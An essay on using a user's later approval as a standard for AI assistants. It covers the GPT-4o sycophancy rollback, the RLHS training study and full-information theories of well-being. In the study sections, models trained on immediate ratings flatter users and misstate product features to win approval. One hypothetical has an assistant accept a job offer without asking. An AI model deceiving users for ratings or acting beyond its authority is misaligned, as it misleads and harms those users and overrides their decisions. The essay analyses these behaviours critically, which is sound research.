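# Retrospective endorsement as a criterion for what an assistant should do

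## What the criterion says and where it came from

Retrospective endorsement is a person's later approval of what someone did for them or of the advice someone gave them. As a criterion for AI assistants, it means that an assistant acts well when the person it helps would approve of the help on looking back. The idea is much older than computing. Parents and doctors say "you'll thank me later", and philosophers have used related ideas to explain what is good for a person (roughly, what that person would want if they knew all the relevant facts) and when anyone may override another person's wishes for that person's own sake. Developers of AI assistants came to it because the ratings people give during a conversation can reward flattery.

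Later approval is one candidate for an alignment target, meaning the thing that developers want an AI system to serve. Other candidates are the user's instructions, preferences or well-being. A precise statement of the criterion needs two times and one person:

Under this criterion, an assistant acted rightly if the user later approves of what it did, and wrongly if the user disapproves. The assistant may have given advice, carried out a task or declined to.

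The present self is the user at the time of the request, and the later self is the same user at the time of the verdict, each with the values they hold at that time. The criterion as stated does not specify how much time passes between the two, what the user learns in between, or whether they still care about the same things at the end. If the gap is only a few seconds, the criterion amounts to a thumbs-up rating of the response.

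For example, a user might ask an assistant whether to take a job abroad or stay at home. Either choice would change what the user cares about. Abroad, they would come to value independence and their work, and mind the distance from their family less. If they stayed, family and old friends would matter more to them each year, and their career would matter less. Each possible course of events is a branch. The assistant has to answer before the user has become either of these people. Only one of the two later selves will exist to give a verdict, and the assistant's answer may help determine which.

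### Readings of the criterion

People mean different things by later approval. One difference is whether the verdict is actual or hypothetical. An actual verdict is what the user later thinks of the act. Someone can ask for it and record it, but only after the act, so an assistant that aims at it has to predict it. A hypothetical verdict is what the user would think under some stated condition, such as having all the facts or time to reflect. It covers users who forget the conversation or never think about it again. But nobody can observe it, and whoever writes the condition has a large influence on the answer.

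Verdicts also differ in whether they judge the outcome, the advice, or what the assistant did. Suppose the assistant recommends the post abroad, the user goes, and the employer collapses within months. The user may deplore the outcome and still think the advice was sound, given what anyone could have known. Or suppose the assistant recommends the move because it misread the contract, and the user meets the love of their life abroad. The user is then delighted with the outcome but has good reason to think poorly of the advice. An assistant with access to the user's email might also accept the offer without asking, and a user who agreed with the recommendation could still resent that.

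Approval is also more than the absence of regret. A user who never thinks about the decision again has no regrets, but has not approved of anything. An assistant that aimed only at avoiding regret could therefore succeed by recommending whatever people tend to forget about. A user can also approve of a decision and still regret it. Someone who stays at home can keenly feel the loss of the life they might have had elsewhere and still judge that staying was right.

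People most easily overlook the distinction between endorsing a choice "in hindsight" and endorsing it "on reflection". A user considering a move abroad could reflect on it this week, before signing anything, using the values they have today and without knowing how the move would turn out. Hindsight comes only after they have lived through the move, so the judgment belongs to a later self whose values the move has already altered. That later self may know how the move turned out without ever having reflected on it.

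A one-sentence version of the criterion can settle several of these matters without anyone noticing. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a test for Sora, the company's video app (quoted in Reece, 2026). After six months with the app, most users should be able to look back and judge that their lives were better than they would have been without it. Otherwise OpenAI would make significant changes and, if those failed, discontinue the app. Under this test, a majority of users judges an outcome in hindsight. They have to compare their six months with the app to six months without it, which they have not lived through. OpenAI announced about half a year later that it would discontinue Sora. But *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (Axios, 2026) attributes the decision to a narrower focus for the company and a shortage of processing power, so the closure is not evidence that anyone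 applied the test.

### Three uses

Suppose we have picked a reading. There are still three jobs that later approval might do.

The criterion might be a standard of right action. In that case, the user's later approval is what makes the help good, so the user can't be wrong about whether it was good.

The criterion might be a training signal, a score that developers use to adjust a model. Even a rough signal that doesn't fully capture what good help is can sometimes produce a model that helps well. The danger is that training pushes a model towards whatever raises the score, and there are ways to raise it other than helping people.

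Later approval might instead be evidence about what helps someone, much as a patient's report is evidence about a treatment. Such evidence can mislead, and other evidence can outweigh it. This is the most modest use of later approval, but it requires an independent idea of what it is to help, because evidence has to be evidence of something.

An objection to one use of the criterion may not apply to the others. The user who went abroad might misremember the conversation and blame the assistant for advice it never gave. A sensible researcher who treats the verdict as evidence would discount it. But if the user's actual verdict is the standard, the memory error makes the assistant's conduct wrong after the fact, which is hard to believe. This gives defenders of the standard a reason to replace actual verdicts with hypothetical ones, which the user would give if they remembered correctly.

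### The rivals

The simplest alternative is for the assistant to follow the user's instructions, within limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends roughly this view. OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It argues that if models chose which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society, the company would end up adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. Another advantage of following instructions is that the assistant has them when it acts. But this approach helps less when the user asks for advice. The user with the job offer has instructed the assistant to answer a question, and obeying that instruction does not determine what the answer should be.

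In-the-moment approval is the rating a user gives during or right after an exchange, before its consequences are known. These ratings are easy to collect in large numbers, but they also reward the assistant for telling a user who is considering a job abroad whatever they hoped to hear about it.

Under prior consent, what the assistant should do depends on what the user agreed to beforehand. OpenAI (2025) applied this criterion to autonomous tasks in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the Model Spec, the assistant and the user share an understanding of what the assistant may do, what it may spend, and what it may access or change. The assistant must keep to that understanding even where a step outside it "seems to be in the user's best interest". An assistant that accepted the job on the user's behalf,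 expecting thanks later, would break this rule even if the user did thank it.

The remaining rival is objective well-being. On this view, help is good if it improves the user's health, friendships, knowledge or anything else that makes a life go well, and the user's opinion at any time does not settle whether it did. The obvious worry is who decides what makes a life go well.

Later approval appeals to people because it seems to avoid the worst problems of both objective well-being and in-the-moment approval. It leaves the final judgment to the user, which objective well-being does not, and it allows an assistant to say unwelcome things, which in-the-moment approval does not reward. Whether it can have both advantages depends on whether the user's later self has any right to speak for the present one.

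### Why developers looked beyond the immediate rating

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores a model's responses based on human judgments, then trains the model to produce high-scoring responses more often and low-scoring ones less often. Its weakness is that raters tend to favor answers that agree with them, so a model can score higher by agreeing. This behavior is usually called sycophancy.

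Sycophancy became a public embarrassment in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's fullest account. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

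Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. A few expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' concerns, and later called that the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

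In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. It promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it described work on measuring how useful its answers are in the long run, not only whether people "liked the answer in the moment".

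The episode gives only limited support to later approval as a criterion. It is good evidence that immediate ratings can mislead, since users in the test group liked a model that OpenAI soon judged unfit for use. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI offered an early assessment of several changes made together and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs data. Users' later verdicts did not expose the problem either. Experts gave the warning before launch, and after launch OpenAI needed only two days of monitoring, which included fresh user feedback. Someone who thinks developers should trust trained judgment over users' ratings, whenever those ratings are given, could cite the same events.

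Long-term satisfaction is also not quite the same as later approval. In the August post, OpenAI also reported that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. But people also return to habits they dislike, so return visits don't measure whether they approve of the advice they got last year. Measuring that requires asking them, as some researchers have begun to do when they train models on judgments made after the outcome is known.

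### What developers now write

The clearest appeal to endorsement in a developer's own rules is in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its Claude models and is used in their training. On dependence, Askell and Carlsmith write, "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". Their example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different, they add, if the person has said that they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence is not in their interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

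The criterion is narrower than a quick reading suggests. It applies to patterns of reliance and is not a general theory of helpfulness. It concerns what the user "would endorse" on reflection, not in hindsight, so Claude has to estimate the verdict from what the user has said and what it can infer, without waiting for a later self to report back. Alongside it, Askell and Carlsmith draw on several rival criteria. Claude should weigh the user's long-term flourishing, which sounds like objective well-being. If asked to fix a bug in a way it disagrees with, Claude should voice its concerns and then try to fix the bug the user's way. They also want people to leave a conversation "feeling better off", which is close to in-the-moment approval, though they rule out flattery as a means to it.

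OpenAI's closest passages to this criterion concern the user's interests and decisions. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI compared the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request conflicts with the user's best interests, as far as the context shows them, but respects the user's final decision. The assistant should consider the user's long-term goals without pursuing aims of its own that the instructions do not imply. The guidance on side effects is slightly related to hindsight, because OpenAI told the assistant to minimize "bad surprises", meaning lasting bad results that the user may never have intended to allow.

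The two companies differ on reliance. The same version of the Spec gained a section called "Respect real-world ties", which users and developers cannot override. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe it as discouraging language or behavior that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant. That description focuses on effects, whereas Anthropic's test refers to what the person would endorse. If a user leans heavily on an assistant for comfort and, after thinking hard about it, is content to do so, Anthropic's test gives weight to that considered view, which OpenAI's description does not mention.

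OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. According to the release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the company added guidance on memory and personalization and reorganized the guidelines around five values: human agency, care, honesty and transparency, harm minimization, and faithfulness to human intent. Faithfulness to intent and respect for agency both concern the person at the time of asking, while care could extend to their future.

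For the user with the job offer, advice of this kind mostly concerns how the assistant should talk to them. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT should not answer a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the person think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* favors more candor. It says the assistant should state its disagreement directly, give its reason and move on, and then help anyway unless the help would be harmful, because the decision belongs to the user. Under either policy, the assistant still has to choose which considerations to raise about the job abroad, and the user would choose different ones after going than after staying.

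## Asking for the verdict after the outcome is known

Much of the advice people want doesn't involve any change in their values. Suppose the user with the job offer asks whether the employer pays for housing, and the assistant says yes because that is the welcome answer. After moving, the user gets a bill for the rent. They still want free housing, but now they know they don't have it. When someone's values stay the same and they only learn more facts, their later judgment is better informed, so it is hard to see why their earlier rating of the answer should count for more.

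Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned this case into a training method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (*RLHS*). Ordinary RLHF collects a rating when the conversation ends, whereas RLHS first simulates what happens when the user acts on the advice and then collects the rating. In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues state that they treat the user's preferences as constant.

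### Foresight value and hindsight value

In their model, the user talks to the assistant until time k and then acts for N further steps. Each step brings a reward, a number for how well the state of the world and the user's action fit the user's preferences. Utility is the sum of these rewards, with later ones counting for less:

U = the sum, from t = k to t = k + N, of γ^t · r(s_t, a_t; θ)

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, a_t is what the user does, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The user's preferences, θ, have no time index because they never change.

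What the user does depends on their state of mind at the end of the conversation, z, which includes whatever the assistant led them to believe. Let EU(s, z) be the utility to expect if the world is really in state s and the user acts from state of mind z. There are two ways to score the conversation, and they average this quantity over different guesses about s:

Foresight value = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

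Hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b is the user's belief about the world, and P is the belief of a world model, a separate predictor that can itself be a language model. The world model uses information w, which does not include the conversation. In both formulas z affects the result through the user's behavior, as it should, since people act on what they believe. In the foresight value, z also determines how likely each state of the world seems to the user, so an assistant can raise that value just by making the user more hopeful. This does not raise the hindsight value, because w excludes the conversation.

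Liang and colleagues score a purchase as 1 if the item has the feature the customer requires, −1 if it lacks it, and 0 if the customer buys nothing. Suppose no television in the shop has the feature, but the assistant claims that one does and leaves the customer 90% sure of it. The customer then expects buying to score 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the assistant is honest, the customer buys nothing and the score is 0, so a rating collected before the outcome is known is higher for the lie. Now suppose the purchase is scored using a world model that gives the television a 20% chance of having the feature. The lie scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is worse than the 0 for honesty. The 20% estimate is wrong, but it doesn't depend on what the assistant tells the customer.

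Liang and colleagues emphasise this last point and conclude that the method works even with an inaccurate world model. They are right about manipulation, but a bad enough forecast can still do harm. If the world model gave the television a 60% chance, the lie would score 0.2, more than the honest answer. Keeping the conversation out of the forecast removes the reward for distorting it, but an assistant would still gain by steering people towards whatever the world model overrates.

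The simulation also has to stop at some point. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps misstates the difference in utility between two assistants by at most γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. Utility over an endless future can span a range of (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ), so the error is at most a share γ^(N+1) of that range. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the share is about 31% after ten steps and under half a percent after fifty. A short simulation can be enough for buying a television, because the buyer sees its resolution on the first evening, but the consequences of a move abroad arrive over decades. With a discount factor of 0.99 per month, a verdict after six months could be off by up to 93% of the range.

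### Training on simulated outcomes

The main experiments simulated a shop where a customer with one absolute requirement saw three options and had to ask a chatbot about their features. The chatbots were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. The customer talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy, and chose the store that had served it better. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons for each chatbot and held back 1,000 of them for validation.

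They compared immediate feedback with two kinds of hindsight. Under partial hindsight, the simulated customer learns some of the outcome, such as whether the item it bought has the required feature. Under oracle hindsight, it learns all of it.

Immediate feedback produced high satisfaction but poor outcomes. With PPO, a training method in which the model keeps generating answers and a learned reward model scores them, Llama-2-7B reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility was −0.71. Since no customer can score below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that lacked the one feature they required. Partial hindsight raised utility to 0.18 and lowered satisfaction to 0.41. With oracle hindsight, utility was 0.24 and satisfaction 0.31. With DPO, which learns directly from stored comparisons, utility was −0.51 under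 immediate feedback and again 0.18 under partial hindsight. Utility under PPO was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7B replaced the 70B model as the world model that predicts outcomes.

One customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The three on offer cost $1,021, $1,816 and $1,486, and the chatbot's instructions listed all of them as 4K. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback replied that the first and third had 8K, so the customer bought the cheapest and was pleased to have saved $465. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight replied that none of the three had 8K, and the customer bought nothing. The experimenters scored the first outcome −1 and the second 0. The customer would favor the first chatbot if asked for a rating at the till, but not if asked after unpacking the television.

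In another scenario, the customer wanted the cheapest 8K set. Two sets had 8K, one at $1,860 and one at $1,438. The chatbot had no information about the resolution of a third set, at $1,010. After training on immediate feedback, the chatbot claimed that the $1,010 set had 8K too. After training on partial hindsight, it recommended the $1,438 set.

Liang and colleagues also simulated restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each restaurant or course has a price and eight attributes, such as the freshness of the fish or the instructor's background, and each attribute is present, absent or unspecified. In the version published in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that hindsight training substantially improved on RLHF across the three settings. But all three settings have the same structure, so the results cover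 only one kind of advice.

Better evidence that the effect generalizes comes from benchmarks unrelated to shopping. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize fabricated content, Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 before either kind of training, 0.50 after training on immediate feedback, and 0.58 after hindsight training. Results on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, differed in the same direction. The model that learned to mislead shoppers seems to have become less reliable on other subjects too.

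### The study with real people

The human study used 200 online participants and 10 shopping scenarios. Each participant took part in one scenario, with a version of Llama-3-8B trained either on immediate feedback or with partial hindsight. Participants were given a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about the feature and the price, with answers generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which determined the regret rate.

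| | Immediate feedback (RLHF) | Partial hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants gave the two assistants almost identical immediate ratings, at the point when a user would normally press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Yet one assistant was misleading them, with a hallucination rate of 80% across the ten scenarios, against 0% for the hindsight-trained model. Once participants knew the outcome, the misleading assistant's rating fell by more than a full point, while the hindsight-trained model's rating stayed the same.

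This is good evidence that asking later can get a different and better-informed answer, and that training on simulated hindsight can help real people. But the design favors the method in one respect, because participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. Truthful answers often lead to no purchase, as with the 8K television, so the hindsight-trained model's ratings were stable partly because some people had nothing to react to. The ratings would also miss the errors of an assistant that was too pessimistic. If it wrongly told a customer that no television had 8K, the customer would leave and never find out, so their rating would not reflect the missed purchase, even though the true utility score would.

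Another weakness is the small number of scenarios. The 100 people who used each assistant all reacted to prepared answers in the same ten scenarios. The differences between the groups are far too large to be chance variation among participants, but ten scenarios are much weaker evidence of how the two assistants would compare across the range of things people ask.

Liang and colleagues report a failure by a chatbot trained with partial hindsight. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and models at $770 and $950 both had them. The chatbot said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. The customer has no complaint on looking back, because the racks do adjust and the customer never learned that the cheaper model's racks do too. The study's price rule divides the cheapest suitable price by the price paid, so the purchase scores 0.81 out of a possible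 1. The simulated customers in training compare two stores, so they will sometimes discover an omission like this through the other store, but evidently not always.

### What the result assumes

The experimenters assigned the requirements, so participants didn't have to work out whether they needed 8K and couldn't decide after a month that they had wanted a smaller screen all along. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of new information, but the study can't test whether hindsight is a good guide to what someone should want.

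Participants learned the outcomes immediately and could not dispute them. They typically finished in about five minutes, so their "hindsight" was a line of text about a product they never owned. The question about housing from the user with the job offer fits this pattern well, as do questions about salary, visas and notice periods. Whether the move was a good idea is a different kind of question, because there is no equivalent of a product specification to check it against, and the user's sense of how it went could shift for years.

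The models were also small, even by the standards of early 2025. The incentive in the formulas does not depend on size, since any system scored on the user's hopes can gain by raising them. But a more capable assistant could mislead more subtly than by misstating a resolution, for instance by choosing which true facts to mention. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve with capability, because better world models predict outcomes more accurately. They present no experiments with large assistants that would show which effect is stronger.

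### When a language model gives the verdict

In training, Llama-3.1-70B acted as both the customer and the judge, so no person gave a verdict. To check this substitute, Liang and colleagues gave each of 10 training scenarios to 30 people and compared the model's preferred store with the majority's. The two matched in every scenario, and the model's actions matched people's 95% of the time.

Matching ten out of ten is less impressive than it sounds, because a model with a true agreement rate of 75% would still do so about one time in eighteen. Majority voting also hides the people who disagreed, while a real user is one person whose verdict may differ from the majority's. Liang and colleagues also don't mention showing these participants any outcomes before they chose a store. The check is therefore better evidence that the model can simulate shoppers' choices and preferences than that it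 can simulate their hindsight.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution. It compared 451 people who carried out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent to 31 language models playing the same customers. The simulated customers were more polite and cooperative than the people and volunteered more information. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, rated interaction quality more generously than people did but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

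Generosity alone need not harm RLHS, because its simulated customer chooses between two stores and being equally generous to both doesn't affect the choice. A judge that overlooks a particular kind of fault is more worrying. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and had models revise them with and without a complaint of the kind a user might make. They then selected the cases where only the revision informed by the complaint fixed the error. A strong language model judge preferred the fixed answer in 80.9% of these cases when a small model had written the revisions, but in only 54.6% when a larger model had. With complaints from real conversations, the rates were 54% and 34%. These last two rates are less reliable, because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether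 a revision had fixed the problem.

RLHS avoids some of this by telling the judge the fact it would otherwise miss. In the shop, that fact is the television's resolution, which someone can write down in advance. But nobody could list beforehand everything the user would come to notice about the move abroad.

Simulated people may also change their minds too easily. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that language models told to play a student with a particular misconception drop it as soon as they receive feedback and solve the problem afresh, with little regard to what the feedback says. A real buyer who has carried a television up three flights of stairs may decide that 4K is fine because they want to justify the effort. A simulated buyer has made no such effort, so its verdict will probably be less affected by that motive than the verdict of the person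 it stands in for.

A factual check of the outcome also cannot replace the user's verdict. In the customer-service study, Zhou and colleagues compared people's judgments with an automatic test of whether the agent had left the company's database in the right state. People judged 70.6% of the failed conversations to be successes, and 33% of the passed ones to be failures or only partial successes. Some of this disagreement comes from flaws in the test, which can reject valid solutions that its designers did not anticipate. Still, training an assistant on verified outcomes would have a different aim from training it on users' later approval.

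### Waiting for real outcomes

Since RLHS, several groups have worked on learning from what happens after a task ends, though often without asking the user for a verdict. *ReLiveGym* (2026) replays weeks of real events to AI agents. After each simulated day, one of its methods adds a record to the agent's memory of what the agent committed to, what happened, and counts such as the number of false alarms. *Learning on the Job* (2026) comes closer to a user's verdict. Its agents also learn through memory, and they receive feedback only after a task ends. The weaker kind of feedback stands in for signals such as a customer confirming that the problem is solved, and the stronger kind gives the correct sequence of actions after a failure. By design, the experiment does not test how noisy such feedback would be in practice, which is a large part of the problem with using later approval.

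Recommender systems, which choose the videos, articles or products that people see, have more opportunity to collect later verdicts because the same users come back for years. But asking users how satisfied they are does not by itself produce a later verdict. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trains on questionnaires about the viewer's immediate experience of the current video, in addition to behavior such as likes and viewing time. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines regret as what the user lost by following a recommendation, and notes that only a few studies take this approach. This measure would catch the dishwasher case, because it compares what the user got with what they could have had.

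Collecting later verdicts is also harder than collecting clicks. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a news platform built for research, whose developers found little or no published work on how users' experience of a recommender changes over time. Engagement with their weekly surveys was very low, even though they kept the surveys short. If mainly very pleased or very angry users respond, a system trained on their answers will learn little about everyone else.

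At least one large trial of personal advice from AI followed up with participants afterwards. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,302 people in the UK, some of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Of those who did, 75% later reported following its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the follow-up came after two weeks and that the rate was 60% for severe personal issues and high-stakes recommendations. The conversations brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with casual ones. But this doesn't show whether participants endorsed the advice, since someone could follow it, feel no better two weeks later, and still be glad to have had it.

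## What the judge would have to know

Two weeks later, people in the British trial who had followed GPT-4o's advice about a job or a relationship could say how things had gone since, but not how they would have gone if they had ignored the advice.

The user with the job offer has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose they go abroad and are content after five years. To say that the assistant was right to encourage them, they have to compare those years with five years at home that never happened. They don't know some facts about those years at home, such as whether their old employer would have promoted them. They also don't know what it would have been like to live that life. Without this knowledge, they may be pleased with the move only because they underrate what they gave up.

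Philosophers of well-being have tried to describe a judge who does know these things. On a full-information account, what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you knew all the relevant facts. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. If someone is fully acquainted with two options and prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option is better for them. The judge in these accounts is hypothetical, unlike a user who answers a survey, but the accounts are the most careful attempts to say what a person would have to know before we should trust their verdict on a life.

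### Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton

Henry Sidgwick considered an early version in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). On this view, a man's future good is "what he would now desire" if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course of action open to him. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88, quotes the formula. The word "now" separates it from hindsight, because Sidgwick's judge foresees the consequences of every option at the time of the decision. A user who looks back has seen the results of only the option taken.

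Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), turned the idea into something closer to a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, although it needs no therapist. The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that Brandt wanted only facts and logic to influence the person's desires. He therefore excluded the influence of prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and even artificially induced relaxation. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process or arise from it, and irrational if it would fade. He proposed to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people would rationally desire.

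However, a desire can withstand the facts because it is stubborn. Sennett's examples are a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger and an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing family, job and friends. Both desires count as rational by Brandt's test. Brandt accepted this consequence, writing that people learn some desires so firmly at an early age that nothing extinguishes them, and that these count as rational. Most readers will take that as a reason to doubt the test. It also suggests that giving a later judge more information will not always improve the verdict, because the attitude behind the verdict may not respond to information.

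Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, complains that Brandt's account is "inherently retrospective". It evaluates desires a person already has and can help reform them for the future, but it gives no guidance about a desire that first appears when the person acts on it. Someone interested in hindsight may see this less as an objection than as a similarity to their own approach.

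In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) starts from an actual person, A, and imagines A+, the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and no faults in reasoning about means to ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual position. Philosophers call a figure like A+ an ideal advisor.

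Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which people often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and he knows that clear fluids would soon help and even ease the homesickness, though Lonnie would find them distasteful. He would therefore want Lonnie to want the clear fluids. Another traveler, Tad, is in the same condition but wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless, which Railton explains by saying that Tad's wants fitted his interests better.

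On Railton's view, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his constitution and circumstances, not because of Lonnie-Plus's opinion. Lonnie-Plus forms that opinion by responding to those facts. This partly protects Railton's view if no such advisor could exist.

Lonnie is also an easy case for ordinary hindsight. If someone talks him into drinking water, he will feel better by the evening and be glad of the advice. He lacks one fact, and learning it doesn't change his tastes or ambitions. He is much more like the customer who wanted an 8K television than the user with the job offer.

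### Why the informed self gives advice

Full information changes a person's needs as well as their opinions, so we can't simply ask what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. Muehlhauser and crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to see a film and would do well to look up the session times. The fully informed version of this person already knows the times and doesn't want to look them up. If a person's good were whatever their informed version wanted for itself, looking up the times would not be part of this person's good, which is absurd.

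Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. Someone commits it by defining a thing by what would be true under some condition, when bringing about that condition would change the thing being defined. The user with the job offer might be wise to spend a week in the foreign city before deciding. A fully informed version of the user would not need the trip, since they already know what the city is like. But if we ask this informed version what the actual user should do, they can recommend the trip, because they also know how little the actual user knows. Railton makes the same point about information in general. A+ wants no more of it because A+ already has it all, but might well want more if put back in A's place.

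Railton admits that A+ may be unable to set aside his own position completely when he advises A. He treats this as a problem of measurement. Giving someone the knowledge to judge their interests may disturb the psychology we hoped to observe, much as merely asking people to reflect on their preferences can change those preferences. He thinks we should therefore be cautious in making claims about people's interests, but not conclude that they have none.

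A real user's later approval already has the form of advice if the user is asked whether the assistant was right to help their earlier self as it did. A user who now knows the city well can still approve of the recommendation to visit first. Asking "Would you want this help today?" would commit the fallacy. Even with the right question, some of Railton's disturbance remains. After ten happy years abroad, the user may see the trial visit as a waste of an airfare, because it is hard to remember not knowing how things would turn out.

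### The same facts in different forms

David Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, raised a difficulty for Brandt's procedure, which confronts a person with the facts. Facts reach us only in words, figures or pictures, and we can respond differently to different representations of the same fact.

Suppose the user will be able to visit their parents twice a year after moving, and the parents will live another fifteen years. The assistant could tell the user that they will see their parents twice a year, or that they have thirty visits left. Given the fifteen years, the two statements are equivalent, yet a person who takes the first calmly may find the second hard to read. Asking for the more vivid representation doesn't settle the matter, because a picture of an empty place at a birthday dinner and a picture of the harbor from the new office are both vivid. There may therefore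 be no single answer to what the user would want if fully informed, because the answer may depend on how they are informed.

Brandt's theory was supposed to explain what a fact's proper weight is, so a defender can't reply that the right representation is the one that gives each fact its proper weight. A better reply is that the person should be shown every representation in turn, though the last one shown could have an unfair advantage.

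Railton had already given two reasons to expect fairly definite answers. One is that we seem to know how desires respond to small changes in belief. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change in belief is a series of small ones, so perhaps we can extrapolate one step at a time from Lonnie to Lonnie-Plus. Railton notes that this works only if the order of the steps makes no difference in the end, which he calls a big "if". The other reason is that people who want different careers or styles of life typically hold different beliefs, and their desires grow more alike as their beliefs do. A+'s beliefs might therefore largely determine what A+ wants. But Railton adds the qualification "at least, given a choice of language", which leaves room for Velleman's objection.

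Real users are a little better off than Brandt's judge, because they learned about life abroad by living it and nobody had to choose how to present it to them. But they know about life at home through a sister's phone calls and friends' photographs, and somebody chose what those would include. Whoever asks for the verdict also has to choose a wording, and "Are you glad you went?" may get a different answer from "Was it worth seeing so little of your parents?" So Velleman's objection applies to hindsight too. It is most serious if later approval is the standard of right action, because that standard requires a single verdict and the user may have several. Someone who treats later approval only as evidence can ask in more than one way and trust the answer less if it changes.

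### Knowing a life from the inside

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that facts may not be enough in any form, and he concludes that the full-information approach is "unworkable". He relies largely on two claims, that some lives can't be evaluated by anyone who hasn't experienced them and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

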